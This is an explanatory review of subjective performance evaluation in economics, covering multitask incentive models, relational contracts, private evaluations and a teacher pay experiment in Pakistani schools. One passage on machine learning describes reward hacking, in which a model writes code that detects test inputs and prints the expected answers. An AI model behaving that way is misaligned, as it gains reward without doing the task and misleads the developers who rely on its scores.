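# Subjective performance evaluation as a remedy for gaming, and the distortions it brings

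## Formulas, judgment and gaming: the basic ideas

Subjective performance evaluation means basing part or all of a worker's reward on a supervisor's judgment that no outsider, such as a court, could check. The main alternative is a formula, a rule fixed in advance that turns measures such as test scores or sales into pay. A well-known weakness of formulas is that people learn to raise the number without doing the work it stands for. Organizations often bring in a supervisor's judgment to deal with this problem, but that judgment has weaknesses of its own.

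The subject involves three parties. An organization (a firm, a school system, a government agency) wants work done. A worker does it and decides, mostly unobserved, how to divide the working day. A supervisor sees more of the work than head office does and reports on it. Economists often treat the organization and the supervisor as one "principal" who hires an "agent". This simplification does little harm when analyzing formulas, but it leaves out a lot when judgment is involved, because a supervisor has friends, may dislike giving bad news, and usually hands out money that isn't their own.

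### What a formula can pay for

Budde (2007) explains in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* that an explicit incentive contract needs performance information that an outside arbiter can confirm, since otherwise the employer could refuse to pay for a good year's work. Economists call such information verifiable. Accounting standards make profit and sales verifiable. Customer satisfaction is harder to verify because the law doesn't regulate customer surveys the way it regulates accounts. A head teacher may see clearly that one teacher makes children curious and another does not, but be unable to prove it.

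So the formula pays for a substitute for what the organization values. The management scholar Steven Kerr called this "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" in 1975. Budde's model shows that the folly is avoidable in principle. If the organization can verify a set of measures so complete that any action that moves one of them also moves another, or moves what the organization values, a formula can align the interests of a manager who doesn't mind risk with those of the owners. But if none of the measures is redundant and even one cannot be verified in court, no formula based on the rest can do as well.

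### Why stronger pay for one task can hurt another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an organization can measure only some parts of a job. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. They treat teaching as at least two tasks, whereas supporters of such pay treat it as one and expect more money for scores to buy more teaching. Standardized tests measure basic skills, but they miss curiosity, creative thinking, and much of speaking and writing. Because the teacher's attention is limited, a larger reward for scores leads the teacher to spend more time on basic skills and less on what the tests miss.

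Their general result is that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the reward should be for any other activity that competes with it for the worker's time. In their algebra, the best rate of pay for test scores is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills and $B_2$ the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one makes effort on the other more costly to the teacher, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which effort on higher-order thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The subtracted term is the damage done to the unmeasured task, and it can be larger than $B_1$.

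In an extreme case, the best contract is a flat wage even when a decent measure of performance exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodeling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and homeowners hate them. The homeowner can measure the finishing date but not courtesy or attention to detail, and in the model a job done without such care is worth nothing. A contractor on a flat fee will still do a certain amount of work and doesn't much mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. With a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all the effort into finishing on time. Buyers of commercial buildings, who can specify and monitor quality, do include such bonuses in their contracts.

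This argument assumes that putting more effort into one task makes the other harder, and that people do some work without a bonus. If teaching basic skills instead made higher-order thinking easier to teach, $C_{12}$ would be negative and the case for paying on scores would be stronger. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend the second assumption on the grounds that workers take some pleasure in work, up to a limit. It seems right for most teachers, but a worker for whom it is false would do very little for a flat wage.

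### Distortion and noise

A test score can be a bad basis for pay because it is noisy or because it is distorted. It is noisy when things other than the teacher's work move it, such as a flu outbreak in the week of the test or an unusually able intake. It is distorted when the actions that raise it are not the actions the school values. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that distortion is a problem by itself. When pay depends on something other than the organization's real objective, incentives generally fall short of the ideal, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

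Baker returned to the point in 2002 and gave distortion a geometrical form, which Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, adopt. List everything a teacher can do. Beside each action write how much a unit of effort adds to what the school values, and call that list $f$. Then write how much the same effort adds to the test score, and call that list $g$. Each list is an arrow in space, and distortion is the angle $\theta$ between the two arrows. With some standard simplifications the best incentive strength, meaning the amount of pay per point of score, is

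$$\alpha = \frac{|f|\,|g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}$$

The angle in the numerator accounts for distortion, and the denominator accounts for noise by multiplying the variance $\sigma^2$ by the teacher's dislike of risk, $r$. Both $\sigma^2$ and $r$ matter because a cautious teacher wants compensation for pay that depends on luck.

In a made-up example, a teacher has three possible activities: teaching basic skills, which adds one unit to value and one to the score; encouraging good writing, which adds one to value and nothing to the score; and drilling pupils in the quirks of the particular test, which adds nothing to value and one to the score. The cost of effort on each activity is half the square of that effort, and luck plays no part. The angle is then 60 degrees and the best rate of pay is one half. The teacher puts half a unit of effort into basic skills, half a unit into drill and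 none into writing. Value minus the cost of effort is one quarter, compared with 1 if the school could pay for value directly. This ratio is the squared cosine of the angle, a measure of alignment that Budde uses. Doubling the rate doubles the effort put into basic skills, but it also doubles the drilling, and value minus the cost of effort falls to zero.

A longer test or another year of data would not improve anything in that example, because averaging reduces noise but does not change the angle. Baker could therefore explain why organizations sometimes put little weight on measures that involve very little luck, a pattern that otherwise looks odd.

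It also explains why a measure can become less useful once money depends on it. A school system may learn a lot from years of standardized tests and still be right not to pay teachers on the results, since doing so would encourage teaching to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that leaving out the bonus may not prevent this, because teachers still have a reason to teach to the test if good scores make them look talented and so lead to later raises or better classes.

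### Gaming, specialization and fraud

Gaming means raising a measured result through actions that add little or nothing to what the measure stands for, like the drill in the example above. In *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, Neal (2011) discusses coaching, as well as hidden actions by educators that contaminate pupils' scores. He recommends tests that vary in format and content, and a separate test that no one has a reason to contaminate because nobody's pay depends on it.

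A teacher who drops essay writing to teach more arithmetic, because arithmetic pays, is doing something else. The pupils do learn arithmetic. The school may regret the trade, and distortion in the pay scheme caused it, but the score still means what it is supposed to mean. (Some economists call this gaming too, so the literature can be confusing.)

A teacher's neglect of hard-to-measure tasks may not even be regrettable. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an organization should often put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak incentives. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus, while another teaches higher-order thinking on a salary. If the first teacher ignores essays, she is specializing rather than gaming the bonus. But splitting jobs only works where the tasks can be separated, and it doesn't prevent drilling for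 the test, which happens within the measured task.

Fraud breaks a rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. A school can prove and punish a case like that. Gaming is harder to punish because it usually stays within the rules. Nobody could prove to a court that a month of practice papers was wasted. Much of the appeal of judgment is that a head teacher who sits in on the lessons might well see that it was.

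### Three ways of adding judgment

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treat subjective assessment as something firms add to a contract to offset the distortions of their objective measures. The research summary *When should managers use discretion* lists three ways to add it: subjective performance measures, flexible weighting of objective data, and adjustments after the fact.

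An organization can keep its formula and add a subjective rating, which depends on the supervisor's opinion. A school, for example, might pay one bonus based on test gains and another based on the head teacher's view of the teaching. The rating can also replace the formula altogether. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared a subjective rating with a formula in an experiment across 230 Pakistani schools.

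Subjective weights leave the measures objective but let the supervisor decide how much each one counts. The accounting researchers Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied such a plan at a large retail bank, which based bonuses on a scorecard of financial and other measures. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, supervisors could ignore measures on the scorecard, add factors that were not on it, and change the criteria from one period to the next. Budde notes that most of the weight went to the financial measures, which is not what the scorecard's inventors intended. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually dropped the plan.

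Discretion to override comes last, when the supervisor may change the result the formula has produced. The company in *Incentive Effects of Subjective Allocations of Rewards and Penalties* ranked its employees on objective metrics, let managers depart from the ranking when giving rewards and punishments, and published both the ranking and the outcome, so everyone could see who had moved up or down. Managers do not always use this power. *When should managers use discretion* reports that they are more reluctant to adjust one person's bonus when it comes out of a shared pool, because they fear discouraging the colleagues who would lose out.

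Moers and Höppe, in *The choice of different types of subjectivity in CEO annual bonus contracts*, compare subjective weights with the option to override, and argue that boards of directors adopt them to solve different problems. The choice depends on whether news that arrives after the contract is signed changes what the chief executive should do. A currency crash, for example, may reduce the year's profit without changing the right course of action, or it may call for a new plan.

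All three leave the worker dependent on someone's opinion, which gives the worker a reason to put effort into swaying that opinion. Economists call such effort influence activity.

### How common judgment is

Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, a survey of research on personnel economics, report that firms without objective measures suitable for a contract often link pay to performance through subjective evaluation and career prospects. Firms that could pay by output often choose not to, they say, partly because of the multitask problem. They see the greatest need for judgment in non-routine work such as management, research and professional services, and expect such work to make up a growing share of jobs because tasks with objective output are easier to automate. They give no percentages for these claims. *The benefits of evaluating performance subjectively*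 (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2005) makes the broader claim that subjective evaluation has a role in "almost all jobs", though the survey behind it covers American car dealerships.

Promotion relies on judgment even where pay does not, because somebody has to guess how a person will do in a job they have never held. An organization can limit this judgment by committing to promote whoever has the best verifiable record. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that such a bureaucratic rule is sometimes worthwhile because it stops people from working to look talented in ways that are of little use to the organization. However, the rule sometimes promotes the wrong person.

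### The vocabulary of machine learning

Developers of artificial intelligence have run into a similar problem and have their own terms for it. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the model attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is only a number, not a payment, and the definition does not assume that the model wants anything.

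A fixed grader, which corresponds to the formula, is a program that scores output by a set rule, such as a suite of tests for computer code or an answer key for mathematics. Many tasks, such as writing an essay or replying to a worried patient, have no answer key. For these, developers may use a language-model judge, a language model that reads another model's output and scores it. They often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria. A rubric for the reply to the patient might award five points for advising urgent care and two for plain language. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points are then added up, so a judge with a rubric falls somewhere between a formula and a free opinion.

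Reward hacking is the counterpart of gaming, in which a system gains reward without achieving what its designers wanted the reward to measure. For example, a model might write code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. To catch this, researchers can train the model on one score, the proxy reward, and keep a second score that they trust more, the reference reward, only as a check. The reference reward is much like Neal's separate test, which doesn't affect any teacher's pay.

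## How a supervisor's judgment can correct a formula, and when the promise is credible

A head teacher can promise a bonus for good teaching, but no court will enforce the promise. A teacher who expects the school to keep the money will go back to drilling pupils on practice papers, so a supervisor's judgment corrects a formula only if the worker expects to receive the bonus.

Economists call such a promise a relational contract. An employer keeps it because breaking it would damage a continuing relationship worth more than the money saved. Baker and colleagues worked out how such a promise works alongside a formula. One formula they thought needed correcting was used at Sears, which paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work, California officials prepared to close Sears's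 auto-repair shops statewide, and Sears dropped the plan in 1992.

### A worker, a measure and two bonuses

In each period the worker chooses an effort level $a$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of making a real contribution worth 1 to the firm. Both sides can see whether the worker has contributed, but neither could prove it in court. Suppose that effort costs the worker $a^2$. The ideal effort is then 0.5, where the cost of a little more effort equals the expected output it adds. At that level, expected output is 0.5 and effort costs 0.25, which leaves a surplus of 0.25 per period for the two sides to divide.

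The firm also has a verifiable measure that equals 1 with probability $\mu a$ and 0 otherwise, where $\mu$ is the measure's responsiveness to effort. This responsiveness averages 1 but varies from day to day. On some days good work hardly moves the measure, and on others a little effort moves it a lot while doing the firm little good. The worker knows $\mu$ before choosing how hard to work, but the firm does not know it. Baker and colleagues gauge distortion by the variance of $\mu$, here called $v$.

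The firm writes a formula bonus, $\beta$, into the contract and owes it whenever the measure is 1. It also promises a judgment bonus, $b$, for a real contribution. The worker accepts the offer or goes elsewhere, sees what kind of day it is, and works. Both sides then see the results. The firm pays $\beta$ because it must, and decides whether to pay $b$. A worker who trusts the firm chooses

$$a = \frac{b + \mu\beta}{2}$$

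A judgment bonus of 1 with no formula bonus produces the ideal effort every day. The worker then receives everything the firm gains from a success, and the firm makes its profit by cutting the base salary. If the worker could earn nothing elsewhere, the salary would be minus 0.25, which is hard to picture in a real job. A formula bonus makes effort vary with $\mu$, which is wasteful because the cost of effort rises faster than effort does. The best formula bonus used alone is $1/(1+v)$, which yields a surplus of $0.25/(1+v)$.

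To see where the loss comes from, suppose responsiveness is 0 on half the days and 2 on the other half, so $v$ is 1. The best formula bonus is then 0.5. The worker puts in the ideal effort on the responsive days and none on the rest, and the surplus is 0.125. If responsiveness instead alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, $v$ is 0.25 and the best formula bonus is 0.8. Effort is then 0.2 on the less responsive days and 0.6, which is more than the ideal, on the more responsive days. The surplus is 0.2.

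### When the firm keeps its word

Suppose the worker has contributed and the firm owes $b$. By refusing to pay, the firm saves $b$ today. Baker and colleagues assume that the worker never again believes such a promise but will still accept a formula, so from then on the firm has to manage with the formula alone. It therefore pays the judgment bonus only if

$$\frac{V(b,\beta) - V_F}{r} \ge b$$

where $V(b,\beta)$ is its profit per period with both bonuses, $V_F$ is its profit with the best formula alone, and $r$ is the interest rate. Dividing by $r$ turns a loss in every future period into one sum today. What the worker could earn elsewhere drops out of the comparison, because the firm has to match it either way.

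Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the ideal judgment bonus is 1. When $v$ is 1, breaking the promise costs the firm 0.125 in every later period, which is worth 1.25 today. That is more than the 1 it would save, so the firm pays the bonus. With a better formula, where $v$ is 0.25, breaking the promise costs only 0.05 a period, worth 0.5 today, so the firm keeps the money. The worker foresees this and doesn't rely on the bonus. The supervisor sees exactly as much as before, but the ideal judgment scheme no longer works because the better formula reduces what the firm loses when workers stop trusting it.

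The firm may still be able to make a credible promise of a smaller judgment bonus. In this example, the largest judgment bonus it would honor is $2 - 4r(1+v)/v$, capped at 1 because the firm has no use for a larger one. If the expression is zero or less, no judgment bonus works. The best formula bonus to pair with a judgment bonus of $b$ is $(1-b)/(1+v)$, which in effect addresses the part of the incentive problem that judgment leaves unsolved.

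| Distortion $v$ | Surplus from formula alone | Credible judgment bonus | Formula bonus beside it | Surplus from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.247 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.227 |

The last column falls before it rises. A firm that improves its measure from the first row to the third has a smaller surplus, because it gains less from the better formula than it loses when it can no longer use the supervisor's judgment. The formula alone would do as well as the mixture in the second row only if distortion fell to about 0.01.

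The analysis so far assumes, optimistically, that the supervisor's judgment is perfect. Baker and colleagues also consider judgment that is distorted in the same way as the measure, perhaps because the supervisor is biased or sees only part of the job. Their main results still hold, but the judgment bonus should then be smaller and the formula bonus larger.

The interest rate here reflects both the cost of borrowing and the chance that the relationship will end, since both make future dealings worth less. An interest rate of 4.5% combined with a 5% chance each period that the relationship ends has the same effect as a rate of 10%. If everyone knows which period will be the last, the promise fails altogether. The firm won't pay in the last period, so it has nothing to lose by refusing in the period before, and so on back to the start. Workers can come and go, provided the firm lasts and each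 newcomer learns how it treated earlier workers.

The punishment in the model is severe, since one broken promise ends trust forever. In practice both sides would gain from restoring trust, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its promises. Baker and colleagues mention this difficulty but set it aside. They also assume that the worker knows how well the firm could do without the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) drops that assumption. In its model, a firm with the bargaining power wants to understate its alternatives so that workers will believe a generous promise, and then to break that promise.

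### When neither works alone

A better formula can instead make judgment credible. Suppose effort is three times as costly, the worker could earn 0.02 elsewhere, the interest rate is 9% and $v$ is 5. With the best formula alone, the firm would now lose about 0.006 a period, so it would close if it lost its workers' trust.

A judgment bonus alone doesn't work either. If the bonus is 0.5, the firm would make 0.0425 a period, which is worth 0.47 today, so it would do better to keep the 0.5 than to pay it. No other size of judgment bonus solves the problem. But if the firm adds a formula bonus of 0.083, its profit rises to 0.046 a period. Its future profits are then worth 0.51 today, just enough to make it pay the judgment bonus.

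Baker and colleagues therefore describe formulas and judgment as complements in some circumstances and substitutes in others. With the costs and interest rate just given, neither is profitable alone, but the combination is profitable when $v$ is between about 3.2 and 10.3. A better formula can make the firm's promise more or less credible, depending on what the firm would do after breaking it. If the firm could continue profitably with the formula alone, a better formula reduces what it would lose by breaking its promise, but if it would have to shut down, a better formula increases that loss.

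Baker and colleagues' main example is Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc-welding equipment that paid no base salary. About half of a worker's pay came from a piece rate and the rest from a year-end bonus based on the supervisor's rating of dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation. The bonuses took half of the profit before tax and bonuses, about twice the company's net income, so the temptation to skimp on them was large. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rate made the workers so productive that the company had too much to lose by breaking their trust. The company's president said in 1975 that the system would not work if employees thought management was dishonest or biased.

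IBM is their example of the opposite movement. As its prospects worsened around 1990, the company abandoned its policy of lifetime employment, pressed staff to take "voluntary" early retirement, and began to judge each business by its own revenue, profit and cash. This fits the prediction that promises become less credible, and firms rely more on formulas, when the future is worth less. Many other theories would also fit, since companies in trouble generally cut jobs and monitor cash closely. Baker and colleagues offer both cases as observations consistent with their model, and neither case can separate the effect of trust from other changes at the time.

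### Adjusting the formula after the fact

A supervisor who changes the weight of a measure, instead of giving a separate rating, faces the same temptation. Suppose the supervisor learns at the end of the day how responsive the measure was. The ideal payment for a good result is then $1/\mu$. If responsiveness alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, the ideal payment is 2 on days when it is 0.5 and 0.67 on days when it is 1.5. The firm can write 0.67 into the contract and leave the other 1.33 to the supervisor's discretion on the days when responsiveness is low. Losing the workers' trust costs the firm 0.05 a period in this case, so it will pay the extra 1.33 only if the interest rate is 3.75% or less.

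Baker and colleagues find that at higher rates, the firm should tie more pay to the contract's formula and less to the supervisor's judgment. It then overpays on days when the measure is easy to move and still underpays on days when it is hardest to move. Judgment is limited as a remedy because the firm is most tempted to refuse to pay when a worker has done good work that the measure was slow to register, which is when the formula most needs correcting.

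### When only the supervisor knows the opinion

The discussion so far has assumed that the worker knows when the firm cheats, but often a worker doesn't. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2007) studies an employer whose view of the work is private. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of an analyst who writes a report for the boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how useful the report was. If she calls it poor to avoid paying a bonus, the analyst can't tell that she is lying, so damage to her reputation can't be relied on to keep her honest.

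Georgiadis shows in the lecture notes *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations* that if one verdict costs the firm less than another, the firm will always announce the cheaper one. The firm will therefore be honest only if it pays out the same total whatever its verdict. Yet the worker must receive less after a bad verdict to have a reason to work, so the difference must go to somebody else or be wasted. Lang (2023) quotes the general result that subjective information is impossible to elicit if the contract is "budget-balancing", meaning that the worker gets whatever the firm pays.

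Firms do not usually burn money, although Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine players and give the proceeds to charity. The result comes from MacLeod's *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003), where the wasted money represents the cost of conflict. A worker who disagrees with a poor rating may quit or retaliate, which can cost the firm as much as it saved on the bonus. The firm would have no reason to rate workers honestly without this wasteful disagreement.

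A small example gives the size of the waste. Effort costs the worker 1, and a good result has a probability of 0.8 if the worker tries and 0.4 if not. A penalty of 2.5 after a bad result is just enough to deter shirking, since shirking makes a bad result more likely by 0.4. But one result in five is bad even when the worker tries, so on average 0.5 a period goes to waste. With a verifiable result the firm could have kept the penalty itself, and nothing would have been lost. (Georgiadis points out that the firm could sell the right to collect the penalties in advance and so recover the 0.5. The buyer would then profit from every bad rating and have a reason to lean on the supervisor for more of them.)

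Because penalties are wasteful, the firm should use them rarely. If results come in several grades, it should punish only the lowest, which is the strongest sign of shirking, and pay everyone else the same. MacLeod therefore finds that pay is more compressed than it would be with a verifiable measure. This gives even an honest employer a reason to pay mediocre and excellent workers alike, which is one possible explanation for bunched ratings. MacLeod also finds that discrimination lowers a worker's performance as well as pay, so a study that compares workers of equal performance may understate the extent of discrimination.

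When the relationship is ongoing, the firm can put it at risk instead of burning money. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, analyzed the case in which the firm reveals its opinion every period. According to Deb, Li and Mukherjee, in *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations*, the best contract in that case has just two levels of pay, and the relationship ends after poor performance. In the numerical example, the firm would pay a bonus of 2.5 after a good result. After a bad one it would pay nothing, but the two sides might part. If the relationship is worth 10 to the firm, a 25% chance of parting costs it 2.5 on average, which is what it saves by withholding the bonus. The firm therefore gains nothing by lying, and it needs to report only whether the result was good or bad.

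*Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) explains coarse ratings differently, by separating the supervisor from the owner. The manager doesn't pay the worker out of her own pocket and cares only about strong incentives. Even if the owner gives her a detailed scale, she uses only the ratings with the highest and the lowest pay. She is tempted to award too much pay, whereas an owner who does the rating is tempted to award too little.

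### Saving up the verdict

Fuchs found that a firm using private opinions wastes less money if it gives them less often. Suppose the firm in the example reviews two periods together and imposes a penalty only if both results were bad. The penalty has to be 12.5, because a worker who shirks in the first period suffers for it only if the second result is bad too. But a worker who tries in both periods has only one chance in 25 of two bad results, so the average waste is 0.5 over the two periods, compared with 1 if the firm gave a verdict each time. The waste is lower because the same penalty deters shirking in both periods.

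This works only if the firm tells the worker nothing about the results until the review is over. A worker who learned after the first period that the result was good would know that the penalty could no longer apply, and would stop trying.

Longer reviews save more but need larger penalties. For ten periods, the penalty in the example is nearly five million times the cost of one period's effort, which no firm could impose. When the only thing the two sides can destroy is their own relationship, its value limits how long a review can be. Fuchs shows that more patient parties can use longer reviews, so the waste can become very small relative to what they produce. He also shows that in an open-ended relationship the firm loses nothing by offering only a constant wage, high enough that the worker fears losing it, and giving no feedback until dismissal. MacLeod, who analyzed a single period,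 found that the firm should use bonuses rather than the threat of dismissal.

Fuchs notes that this fits survey evidence in which only 5% of workers reported commissions or piece rates and 25% reported bonuses based on subjective measures. But flat pay would also follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured tasks, so these figures are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

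In a model by Deb and colleagues, a firm also uses bad reports sparingly when the private opinions belong to co-workers. The firm pays a team bonus by relational contract and can add pay based on what team members report about each other. Using those reports reduces the bonus that the firm must be trusted to pay, but it also wastes some surplus, so a patient firm does without them. Even an impatient firm cuts a worker's pay only when the team's output is at its lowest and the co-worker also sends the worst report.

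A more basic objection to the schemes of Levin, MacLeod and Fuchs is that the firm tells the truth in them because it is exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024), in *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation*, show that tiny disturbances ruin this balance. They remark that even whether the employer has a pen and checkbook handy would be enough to tip the decision. If the firm privately learns that next year looks slightly better than expected, it prefers to pay the bonus and keep the worker. If next year looks slightly worse, it prefers not to pay. The bonus then depends on the outlook rather than the work, so the worker has no reason to try.

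Their solution is to have the worker report whether he tried at the end of the period, at the same time as the firm reports whether the result was good. If the reports don't match, the worker pays a small fine and the relationship becomes a little more likely to end, so both sides have a positive reason to be truthful. For this to work, the worker has to shirk occasionally. If he always tried, the firm would expect him to report effort whatever it had observed, and could match his report without looking at the result.

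Bhaskar and colleagues also object that Fuchs's long reviews are too easy to pass. With the numbers used above, a worker who did nothing for ten periods would still escape the penalty more than 99% of the time, so only its enormous size would deter him. Their preferred scheme is much more like an ordinary sales target, because a worker is likely to earn the bonus only through consistent effort.

### Feedback as a reason for honesty

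Withholding feedback from workers is an awkward recommendation, since firms say feedback is one of the main purposes of appraisals. Zábojník (2010), in *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback*, cites a survey in which 53% of respondents put feedback among the top three purposes and 69% put salary administration there. He argues that feedback can itself keep the supervisor honest, even when both sides know their relationship will last only two periods. By the reasoning of Baker and colleagues, no promise would be credible in such a relationship.

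In Zábojník's model, the worker doesn't know his own ability, and his effort is worth more if he is able. He learns from a good rating after the first period that he is able, so he works harder in the second. This gives the firm a reason to rate generously, which counters its incentive to save money with low ratings.

Suppose a good rating would lead to extra effort worth 8 to the firm if the worker is able, but only 3 if he is not. If the contract attaches 5 of extra pay to the good rating, the firm gains by giving it to an able worker and loses by giving it to one who is not. The firm therefore has an incentive to rate honestly, and nobody has to burn money or end the relationship. The scheme also motivates effort in the first period, because the supervisor judges ability from the worker's contribution, so working harder earns a better rating.

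The argument depends on three conditions that a real workplace may not meet. First, the rating has to be on record with pay tied to it by contract, so that the firm can misstate its opinion but can't give a high rating and then refuse to pay. Second, ability has to affect how productive effort is, which is more plausible for an engineer than for a janitor. Third, the firm needs a verifiable measure of at least some value, because only a formula can motivate the worker in the last period, when there is no later effort for a rating to influence. If the formula is worthless, a good rating produces no extra effort, and the firm can't credibly attach extra pay to it. Even with a decent formula, the firm has to depart from what would otherwise be the best formula for the second period in order to make the first period's ratings honest.

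Fuchs and Zábojník disagree about feedback because they make different assumptions about what a worker learns from it. In Fuchs's model, a worker who gets a good report learns only that he is safe from the penalty, so he relaxes. In Zábojník's, he learns that his effort is worth more than he thought, so he works harder. Many real appraisals probably have both effects. Which is larger likely depends on how much people still have to learn about themselves, so feedback should do more good for a new recruit than for someone twenty years into the same job.

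Fuchs and Zábojník also find that a firm with several workers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the total payout in advance. Fuchs suggests a tournament, in which the firm must award the prize to someone and saves nothing by lying about who won. Zábojník considers a forced distribution, in which the firm commits to giving a set number of each rating. This removes the temptation to underrate everyone, but with few workers it also makes the ratings less informative, because if both members of a two-person team are excellent, they can't both come first. In his model, a forced distribution is therefore worthwhile when the workforce is large or the verifiable measure is poor.

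## Field evidence that judgment reduces gaming

Comparing output alone can't settle whether judgment works as a remedy, because two pay schemes can raise output equally even though one leads to much more gaming. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports the most informative test so far, which recorded both how teachers taught and how their pupils scored in a chain of private schools in Pakistan. Earlier experiments had mostly combined judgment with a formula. In this one, some teachers were paid purely by formula and others purely by their manager's opinion, with the same raises at stake.

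### Three kinds of raise

The trial covered 234 schools and one pay cycle, from January to December 2018. In one group of schools, every teacher got a 5% raise. In the other two groups, raises depended on how each school ranked its teachers. The top tenth got 10%, the next 30% got 7%, and the middle got the usual 5%. Most of the rest got 2%, and the bottom 2% got nothing. All three contracts cost the chain the same.

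In the second group, a principal or vice principal ranked the teachers as their manager. The manager gave each teacher between four and ten criteria, such as better control of the class, help with an after-school event or progress in pupils' spoken English. Managers had complete discretion over what to prioritize and how to score it.

In the third group, the ranking came from tests in June and January. The formula compared each pupil with every other pupil in the chain who had started at the same level, then averaged the results across each teacher's pupils. Teachers whose pupils started at a low level were therefore not at an obvious disadvantage.

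Andrabi and Brown assigned schools to contracts at random, with about four times as many on manager ratings as on each of the other contracts, because the chain asked for more schools on that contract. The two performance schemes had the same spread of raises, so any difference in their effects should come from how the schools ranked teachers. To measure those effects, the researchers tested and surveyed pupils in January 2019, filmed 6,800 hours of lessons, and collected data from teachers' clock-in and clock-out machines.

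The table gives each scheme's effect compared with flat raises. The last column is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large between the two performance schemes if they had the same effect.

| Outcome | Raises set by test scores | Raises set by managers | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.89 |
| Socio-emotional index (standard deviations) | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
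| Love of learning (standard deviations) | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Wish to change school (standard deviations) | +0.09 | −0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Test preparation (minutes per 20 minutes of class) | +0.58 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Quality of teaching (7-point scale) | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Days at work | +2.4 | +5.9 | 0.30 |

### Equal gains in learning

Pay based on manager ratings and pay based on test scores both raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Teachers paid on manager ratings also came to work about six more days than those on flat raises, who averaged 145 days, but this was not statistically distinguishable from the smaller increase under test-score pay.

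The gains under test-score pay seem to reflect real learning. Some questions on the January test covered the previous grade's material, and others came from international tests. The chain's own exams never include either kind, so teachers had no reason to drill pupils on them. Scores on these questions rose at least as much as scores overall. The January test counted toward raises in the test-score schools, so it was not the separate kind that Neal recommends, but these questions served much the same purpose.

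The formula did not lead to more cheating either. Schools marked the June test themselves, and the marker was often the pupils' own teacher. When the researchers re-marked a sample, they found little manipulation, and most of it involved teachers raising pupils from just failing to just passing. Manipulation was no more common under one contract than another.

### More drill under the formula

The evidence on gaming comes mainly from the lesson videos. Teachers on flat raises spent 0.14 minutes of a 20-minute observation on practice tests, test-taking strategies or talks about the importance of doing well. Test-score pay increased this about fivefold, to roughly 0.7 minutes, while manager ratings had no clear effect.

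The increase is proportionally large but small in absolute terms, from about 8 seconds to about 43, and test preparation still took up less than 4% of class time. Some practice with an exam's format is probably useful, so not all of the extra time was gaming. The formula encouraged some drill, but these teachers did not come close to abandoning the curriculum.

Teachers paid on test scores also lectured more, yelled more and used more punitive discipline, while teachers paid on manager ratings did not. These changes are better described as distortion than as gaming, because the learning they produced may be real. Both performance-pay schemes led teachers to adapt lessons more to pupils of different abilities.

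The harm to pupils is less certain than the change in teaching. The socio-emotional index combined survey answers about love of learning, ethical behavior, curiosity, interest in the wider world and whether pupils wanted to change schools. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower under test-score pay than under manager ratings, a gap significant only at the 10% level. Neither scheme differed clearly from flat raises on the overall index. The clearest effect was on one survey question, where pupils under test-score pay were more likely to say they wanted to change schools.

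Another reason for caution is that pupils in the test-score schools started the trial about 0.13 standard deviations behind those in the manager-rated schools in mathematics. Andrabi and Brown adjusted the test results for earlier scores, but they had no earlier survey for adjusting the socio-emotional results in the same way. Pairing similar schools before the random assignment would have removed only part of the problem.

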